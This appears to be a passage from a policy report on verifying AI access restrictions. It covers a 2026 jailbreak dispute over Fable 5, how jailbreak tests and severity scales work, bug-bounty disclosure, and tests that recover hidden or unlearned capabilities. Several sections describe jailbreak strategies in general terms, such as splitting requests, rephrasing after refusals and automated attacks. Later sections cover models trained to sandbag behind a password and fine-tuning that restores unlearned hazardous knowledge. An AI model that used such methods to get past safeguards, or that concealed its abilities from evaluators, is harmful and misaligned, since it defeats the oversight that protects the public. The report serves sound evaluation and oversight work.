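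This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker little, but it's weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws Amazon reported. A more useful test would apply the same technique to tasks that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't do but the unrestricted model can. If Fable 5 then failed or refused, Anthropic's conclusion would be much more convincing.

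Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* that Anthropic had sent her the White House's report on the jailbreak and wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). By her account, IT experts had asked Fable 5 to help find and fix bugs. The model refused one wording of a request about deliberately insecure code but accepted another, and the experts then did some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for defenders.

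Her opinion deserves some weight because she had read the report and has relevant expertise. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she describes no tests of her own in the quoted passage. Someone who had read Amazon's underlying data or tried the technique on harder targets might have judged the report differently.

The government explained its position mostly through officials' remarks. CyberScoop describes the administration as alarmed by Amazon's report. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable could return to general release. He also said Anthropic had refused, before the order, to fix the jailbreak. No such request appears in Anthropic's published timeline, so outsiders can't tell whether the company turned down a specific demand or the two sides understood a conversation differently.

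There is a reasonable case for acting first. Fable 5 had been public for three days, the warning came from a large technology company, and officials may not have known how far the technique extended. A short suspension would have done far less harm than a serious attack on a power grid. But this argument weakens with each day that the government has access to the model and can test it, and more than two weeks passed before the controls ended.

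### Which standard the jailbreak had to meet

Amazon's finding contradicted the literal form of claim 3, that nobody outside the approved group can get the blocked help. Anthropic argued that not all blocked help is dangerous. It had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can get help with requests in this margin without unlocking the dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said Amazon's finding was such a case.

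The design is sensible, since a filter that stops only clearly harmful requests will miss many that are slightly disguised. But it makes the restriction harder to verify. If the developer decides after each jailbreak whether the task was dangerous or blocked only as a precaution, it can describe almost any failure as minor. Before a release, a monitoring body could ask the developer to list which blocked tasks belong in each group. If a tester then got the model to do one of the dangerous tasks, the restriction would have failed by the developer's own standard.

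In June, the industry seems to have had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Given the same report, the government could treat any successful bypass as a failure, while Anthropic could count only bypasses that gave the attacker something weaker models don't provide.

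An evaluator that both sides accepted could have tested the disputed point within days. CAISI was an obvious candidate, though it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is CAISI's view of the earlier version, it's hard to reconcile with the decision to suspend the model over a weakness in those safeguards. CAISI may have judged the safeguards as a whole while other officials focused on the one weakness, but only a published assessment would settle this.

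### Who kept access during the suspension

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some early testers of Mythos Preview could still use it a week after the order. The industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they had kept access. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

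This left some companies with a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release, while the public lost one with strong safeguards. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the early testers had gone through selection. But Constantin argues that the export rule determined who kept access, rather than merit. ENISA had presumably been selected for the same defensive purpose as Cisco.

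An auditor would have had to treat Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as separate models with separate rules, even though news reports often called the first two "Mythos". Someone who searched the June logs for any use of a Mythos model would have found Dragos's requests and might have wrongly reported a violation.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the reported technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic might notice a user who repeats the same blocked request,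 but a high blocking rate alone doesn't rule out a patient attacker succeeding.

Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier detects the request but doesn't remove Fable 5's ability to identify the vulnerabilities. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The fix therefore probably changed very little about what a user could obtain for the tasks in Amazon's report. This supports Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor, but it also makes the classifier look more like a condition for ending the dispute than a large gain in safety.

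Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the original filters. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate. If programmers sent 50 million harmless requests a week, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in that rate would mean 50,000 extra interruptions, and a rise of 2 points would mean a million. A monitoring body that demands a fix should ask for the false-alarm rate along with the blocking rate, because a developer can always block more attacks by blocking more of everything.

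The episode ended when Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated an agreement to release the models with new safeguards, according to CyberScoop. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and faster reports of significant jailbreaks. These commitments may make another dispute less likely, but they don't settle who decides when the company and the government interpret the same evidence differently.

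### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

The group in the April incident reportedly got in through a contractor's environment, so a failure rate should be based on the number of outside environments from which somebody could reach the model, rather than on the total of about 50 organisations, which would give 2%. Anthropic has said only that it works with a small number of vendors. The number of failures is just as uncertain, because this one became public when a person talked to a journalist. Intruders who kept quiet, as a spy would have every reason to do, would not be counted.

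The June case has the same problem. One reported jailbreak in the first three days could mean that Fable 5 was easy to jailbreak, or that Amazon's researchers were unusually skilled and persistent. Nobody has published how many people tried and failed, or how many succeeded without reporting it. Both cases also attracted attention because they involved a famous developer's strongest models, and a similar lapse at a smaller company might never have made the news.

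A monitoring body could begin to estimate the rate of unauthorised access if every developer had to report each confirmed case, including cases at its suppliers, and the number of accounts and outside environments that could reach its restricted models.

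## Jailbreak tests of a model's safeguards

The 2026 cases gave no failure rate because nobody knew how many people had tried to get past the safeguards. In a jailbreak test, the evaluator chooses who attacks the safeguards, what they ask for and how long they keep trying, so it can count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Tests are the best evidence on claim 3, that people outside the approved group can't get the restricted capability from the version open to them. But a result applies only to the kind of attack the evaluator ran, so it means little without a description of the test.

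### Designing a test

The evaluator has to decide which attacker the test represents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes attackers ranging from mid-tier states to moderately skilled individuals who attack large numbers of poorly defended systems. A test that gives amateurs one account and an afternoon each provides some evidence of whether the safeguards would stop moderately skilled individuals, but almost no evidence of whether they would stop a state.

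The number of accounts matters because a developer may treat accounts differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher-risk, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer. A tester who sends a hundred suspicious requests from one account may therefore spend most of the test attacking a stricter model than a new user would get. Developers also ban accounts, and if they turn bans off so that testers can keep working, the test measures only the refusals and filters. The test report should mention this.

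The evaluator also needs a list of requests that the safeguards ought to block. After the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published one for cybersecurity, with four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which Fable 5's classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as exploit development and break-in tests, which they should also block for now.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, much of which they block only as a safety margin.
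- Benign work, such as debugging, which they should let through.

The test requests should come from the prohibited and high-risk categories, not from the safety margin. In the high-risk category, Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. This is awkward to test because an evaluator would have to run those models too before deciding whether an answer counts as a failure.

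Somebody then has to score the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the information may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it. Software can easily count refusals, but checking whether the attacker can finish a harmful task gives much better evidence. OpenAI tested its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many the model solved over hundreds of steps.

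As long as testers may split up their requests, scoring finished tasks would also catch the student who obtained an exploit in eleven harmless-looking pieces. The assembled exploit would run, even though each piece would pass a check for forbidden content.

Finally, the tested version has to match the one customers use. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.6 a custom connection that mirrors the product. An evaluator could check the match by buying an ordinary subscription after release and repeating a sample of the attacks. Each access tier also needs its own test. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, so an evaluator can infer little about what a Blue customer could get from a good result for the standard version.

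### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks work for one request and fail for the next. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, is more concerned with universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he contrasts a model that says something toxic once with a method for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information from a model, through all the exchanges that a harmful project requires.

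OpenAI also focuses on universal jailbreaks. It argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially.

This depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges and the attacker's jailbreak works 90% of the time. If every refusal forces the attacker to start again, only about one run in 200 will reach the end (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). But if the attacker can rephrase the refused request and carry on, the attack takes about 56 requests, of which five or six fail, and the number of requests grows in proportion to the length of the attack. OpenAI's argument is therefore much stronger if a few blocked requests get an account banned, which is another reason to record whether bans were active during a test.

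### Repeated attempts

The calculation for Fable 5's new classifier, in which a 1% success rate per attempt gave a 63% chance of success over 100 attempts, follows a general formula. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, the chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 95% after 300. At 0.1%, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance, which may take weeks by hand but only minutes with a program.

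Bans make it harder to repeat jailbreak attempts. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, 100 attempts require about 20 accounts, which are easy to get on the public version of a model but hard to get in a vetted programme.

Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. An average success rate of 1% could come from a filter that always misses one particular request in a hundred and always catches the other 99. Someone who wanted an answer to one of those 99 would fail however often they repeated the request. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better over time, so the success rate of the first 100 attempts may greatly underestimate that of the next 100.

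In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker converses with the model and changes strategy based on its replies. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts the attacker is allowed. It reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test. A monitoring body should prefer this kind of score to an average, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

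### When no attack succeeds

If all 300 jailbreak attempts in a test fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. This bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind, so it doesn't cover other methods an attacker might try.

OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without one, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then added protections that reduced this attack's success rate to 0%, but that result does not show how well the safeguards would block other attacks.

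AISI tested the same model's safeguards over several rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI so that it could fix them. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, including some that worked through long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's skill intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported method before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The 0% result was accurate for the one attack it measured, but would have been badly misleading as a measure of the safeguards as a whole.

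Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen requests and answers. They are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, invited attackers found no universal jailbreak in an early version, but participants in a public challenge found one in a later version. The versions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the public challenge also brought in people and ideas that the invited group didn't have.

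Developers have since added more layers of safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it. By OpenAI's own measurement, its monitoring system for the GPT-5.6 models caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set.

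Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Outsiders did some of that testing, which makes the result better evidence than an equally long test by Anthropic alone. But readers can't tell from the total hours how many different methods the testers tried or what they would have counted as universal.

Outsiders still find universal jailbreaks in other models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has some stake in more outside testing, but AISI's results support the same conclusion.

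### How long experts need

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report, so how long it takes to find one is more informative than whether it succeeds.

| Model | Period | Blocked area | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
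| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The first tester applied a publicly known method, while the one who needed seven hours had to invent a new one. That is real progress, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that a novice would take far longer. The 2026 figures concern cyber misuse, where filters have to let through a lot of similar legitimate work, so they don't show that progress stopped. AISI has generally found safeguards against biological misuse harder to bypass, and Davies compares five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content.

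The GPT-5.5 test covered every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version released to the public prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

These times may overstate or understate the difficulty for a real attacker. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the safety monitor and immediate feedback from the classifiers, none of which a criminal would have. A criminal group, however, can keep trying for months and wait for someone else to publish a method.

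Counting only hours of expert time also leaves out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system, which eventually gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. An evaluator should report the number of requests alongside the hours. A method that takes six hours and 40 requests is a much bigger problem than one that takes six hours and 40,000, because the developer is far more likely to notice 40,000 requests.

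AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes robustness mainly to the effort a developer puts into its defences. A monitoring body therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer than an older one, so it needs to test each model.

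### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI introduced Astra in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives results for other areas. OpenAI alone ran these tests.

| Jailbreak prompts about | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
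| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the cyber results do not overlap, running from 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol and from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra.

The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. OpenAI had AI models write them to get past its GPT models, and it says the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore to be expected. Astra had also trained against some of the attackers, although half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. The table is good evidence that Astra resists the attacks that worked on Sol, but it doesn't show how Astra would fare against attacks designed with equal effort to get past Astra.

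Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who picked ten of the cyber prompts at random would have about a 59% chance of including at least one that Astra doesn't refuse (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59).

That attacker would still have to get past the classifiers, which OpenAI left out of this test. For Sol, 41% of the cyber jailbreaks got past the model, and OpenAI's monitoring missed 19.4% of the cases in its own test set. If the two layers failed independently, about 8% might get past both. They may not, because a disguise that works on the model could easily work on the monitor too. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but the only way to measure the combined protection is to attack all the layers at once.

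OpenAI also red-teamed Astra's safeguards. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require that the method unlocks forbidden help and leaves the model capable of doing the work, though they may have found weaker ones. OpenAI's account of this red-teaming includes no AISI test of Astra's safeguards. Such a test could have allowed a direct comparison with Sol, whose safeguards AISI had broken in every round.

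SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested whether the safeguards on Astra and Sol refused harmful biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Sol refused 66.2%. Astra let through 95.3% of harmless requests and Sol 99%, so Astra wrongly blocked nearly five times as many. This is probably the fairest published comparison of the two models because SecureBio decided which requests a model should refuse, although OpenAI published the figures in its own system card.

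### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had begun writing with its partners during the June dispute. The scale has four criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers take an attacker further beyond existing tools, up to work at expert level |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack |
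| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | Other attackers can get hold of the technique more easily |

The evaluator adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer may raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

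Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A zero on this criterion ends the scoring, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is public and takes no effort. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

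People could still disagree about how the scale applies to Amazon's finding. Weaker models could produce the same results, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline rates CJS-0, unless the technique would also have worked on harder flaws. Before scoring it, somebody has to decide whether to rate the answers Amazon obtained or those its method could have obtained, which was more or less the original dispute.

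A developer that helps write the scale for its own failures has a conflict of interest, particularly when the scale appears days after a dispute and could give the lowest rating to the developer's account of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the framework but point out that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Publishing the criteria reduces this problem, because an outsider with the same evidence can calculate a score and compare it with the developer's. The rule against lowering a score also helps. But the developer usually has the best evidence on capability gain, and that criterion alone can end the calculation. A monitoring body could ask the developer and an independent evaluator to score each jailbreak separately, then publish both scores.

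Two of the criteria, discoverability and capability gain, could have odd effects. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so a developer can get a lower rating by keeping the finding secret. Secrecy does reduce the danger temporarily, but the rating should rise as soon as the method leaks. The score for capability gain depends on whether the answers help experts as well as novices. That may suit cybersecurity, but OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns help for novices, so a biology version of the scale would need a different test.

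OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. If this leads developers to use the same scale, a monitoring body could at least compare their reports.

### Bug bounties and disclosure

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It can draw on far more people than a test with a few contractors, and it continues after a model's release. As evidence, it has the same weakness as the threat reports, because a developer that announces three valid submissions hasn't shown how many people tried or for how long. If nobody wins the bounty, the safeguards may be strong, or the best attackers may have stayed away.

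Barton-Cooper and Gleave give reasons why researchers might stay away from jailbreak bounty programs. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings for grading against criteria that the developer doesn't publish. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. If the same method works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company.

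These agreements have a reasonable purpose, since a working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous until the developer fixes it. But they also keep the evidence from monitoring bodies, which then can't count or grade the failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep harmful prompts and answers secret but let researchers notify governments and other affected developers at once, and describe their work in general terms after a fix.

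Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much closer to this. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other developers and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, so a skilled attacker has less reason to spend weeks on it. Anthropic had not opened a similar channel for biology when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August.

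Other developers offered less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products, where researchers cannot describe a method and have no assurance that anyone will act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The two authors suggest that fear of liability may play a part, because a record of known risks could later help people suing the company. They have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also be due to too few staff handling the inbox.

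The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has been a neutral channel for reports of software flaws since 1988. It coordinates repairs among the affected companies and publishes advisories afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT centre, though its usefulness depends on whether developers respond.

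A clearinghouse would still count only the jailbreaks that people chose to report. Repair times could be the most useful figures for a monitoring body, because they are measured from the date of a report and don't depend on knowing how many people tried to jailbreak the model. The clearinghouse would have to retest each fix on the public version of the model, using both the original method and variations of it, before recording the fix as complete.

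## Tests for capability that remains in the model

A jailbreak test measures what people can get from a deployed model despite its safeguards. A developer may also make a stronger claim, that the model no longer has a dangerous ability or never acquired it. If that is true, even a user who gets past every safeguard or a thief who copies the weights does not obtain the ability. Evaluators check the claim by trying to restore the ability, because a developer relying on a false claim may have relaxed its access rules for an ability that somebody can bring back within hours.

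### Four ways to suppress dangerous help

Of the four main ways developers can stop a model from giving dangerous help, only unlearning and data filtering aim to change what the model can do.

| Method | What the developer does | What remains for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Trains the model to decline certain requests | The full ability, behind the refusals |
| Classifier | Runs a separate model that blocks requests or answers | The full ability, for anyone who can run the model without the classifier |
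| Unlearning | Trains the finished model further to erase knowledge | Often most of the knowledge, in a form that ordinary prompts don't reach |
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous texts before training | General skills, to which the attacker must add the missing knowledge |

Refusals offer little protection once somebody can train the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly 0%, and the training could preserve its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions.

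Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. It is a realistic attack on a model whose weights have been published or stolen, and on a hosted model if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but writing an exploit draws on the same programming knowledge as fixing a bug.

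### What counts as a latent capability

To test for latent capabilities, evaluators need to say exactly when a model has an ability it doesn't normally show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, which would supply much of the ability. If a model possesses a capability but the evaluator doesn't know a reasonable prompt that elicits it, the capability is hidden from the evaluator.

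This definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, as Greenblatt and his co-authors acknowledge. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model to use those abilities, so a test of an access restriction needs a broader definition. Under the broader definition, a model has a latent capability for a task if it normally does the task badly but does it well after a change that supplies much less than a model would need to learn the task from scratch.

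Suppose a model answers virology questions no better than chance, and an evaluator fine-tunes it on ten examples. If it then correctly answers hundreds of questions on topics the examples never mentioned, the knowledge must already have been in the model, because ten examples can't contain it. If the same improvement takes millions of words from virology papers, the evaluator may have taught the model knowledge it lacked. The distinction is a matter of degree between these cases, so a test report should state how much training the evaluator used.

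### Comparing the public and safeguards-off versions

The simplest test is to give the public version and the safeguards-off version of a model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call the two evaluations post-mitigation and pre-mitigation, and argue that developers should report both. A low score for the public version could come from strong safeguards on a dangerous model or from a model with little ability. In the second case, the safeguards may never have been seriously tested, and could fail when the developer puts them on a stronger model.

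They illustrated this with four models from 2024. Without access to versions that had no safeguards, they estimated ability with chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals, then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests to see how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models therefore had similar knowledge but very different safeguards, which neither measurement would have shown alone.

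The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained it further on biology, it scored above human experts. Part of that rise came from the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the refusals.

If both versions score low, the evaluator can't conclude that the ability is missing. The developer may have removed the refusals but left the effects of unlearning in place, or the model may underperform for a reason unrelated to refusals. The evaluator then has to try harder to draw out the ability, which researchers call elicitation.

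### Better prompts and tools

A model's test score may fall well below its limit, because prompts, worked examples, software tools and repeated attempts can all raise the score without changing the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In the first published results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

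Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its full ability. A model that writes one working exploit against a realistic target has at least some ability to write exploits, whereas a thousand failed attempts show only that the prompts, tools and time used weren't enough.

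A success proves that the capability remains only if the evaluator can rule out luck and outside help. A model that picks answers at random gets about a quarter of four-way multiple-choice questions right. A model may also have seen the exact problem in training, or the prompt may have contained the answer. A working exploit for a flaw that the evaluator planted last week has none of these problems.

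The missing upper bound is a limited problem for misuse, because an access restriction has to withstand human attackers and the evaluator only needs to be better at elicitation than they are. An evaluator could plausibly outperform amateurs, particularly with a safeguards-off version of the model and the ability to fine-tune it, but may have no advantage over a state with its own specialists and stolen weights.

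More effort may also reveal little if testers put it into the wrong method. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer each biology question and took the most common answer. Adding more copies didn't improve the results. A long list of failed methods is therefore less reassuring if the methods are similar.

### Fine-tuning briefly and measuring recovery

To find out how well fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have them. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore full performance without the password. For coding, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write code like a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password.

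Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

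When the demonstrations contained many mistakes, fine-tuning left performance below the locked model's true level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones, could often make up for this if the starting answers weren't too bad. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is therefore least reliable where the model is better than anyone who could write them. An evaluator can find an expert to demonstrate most known attack techniques, but not a kind of attack that no person has thought of.

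*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. But a password-locked model is an easy case in one respect, because its full ability is certainly there, while evaluators don't know in advance whether an unlearned model retains any.

### How much unlearning removes

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used each method to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology, then tried to recover it with eleven kinds of attack. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by altering its weights or internal activity. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing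 scores about 25%. The table shows the original model and four of the methods.

| Model | Before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering restored about 90% of the capability that the RR model seemed to have lost, while prompting raised its score by just two points. An evaluator who only wrote prompts would therefore have concluded that RR had worked almost perfectly. TAR resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

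Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one update of the weights after a small batch of examples. Some of their fine-tuning data were biology papers, which could have taught the model a little, but that is unlikely to explain such a fast recovery. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous topic restored most of an RMU model's dangerous abilities. That study concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge instead of removing it.

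Fine-tuning tests are also useful for models that only the developer can fine-tune. In experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning generally recovered more capability than the best prompt attacks did, and models that were easier to restore by fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. If brief fine-tuning fails to restore an ability, a new jailbreak probably won't either. This pattern was found in only one small model and one subject, but it gives the evaluator some evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

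Newer unlearning methods may last longer, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes one, warns that practitioners may trust unlearning too much as a safety guarantee. A monitoring body should also check for damage to neighbouring knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the usual tests cover subjects far from the erased one, so a model can lose a lot of safe, expert-level biology knowledge while its general score stays high. It adds questions on subjects close to the erased one to detect this loss.

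### Leaving the data out

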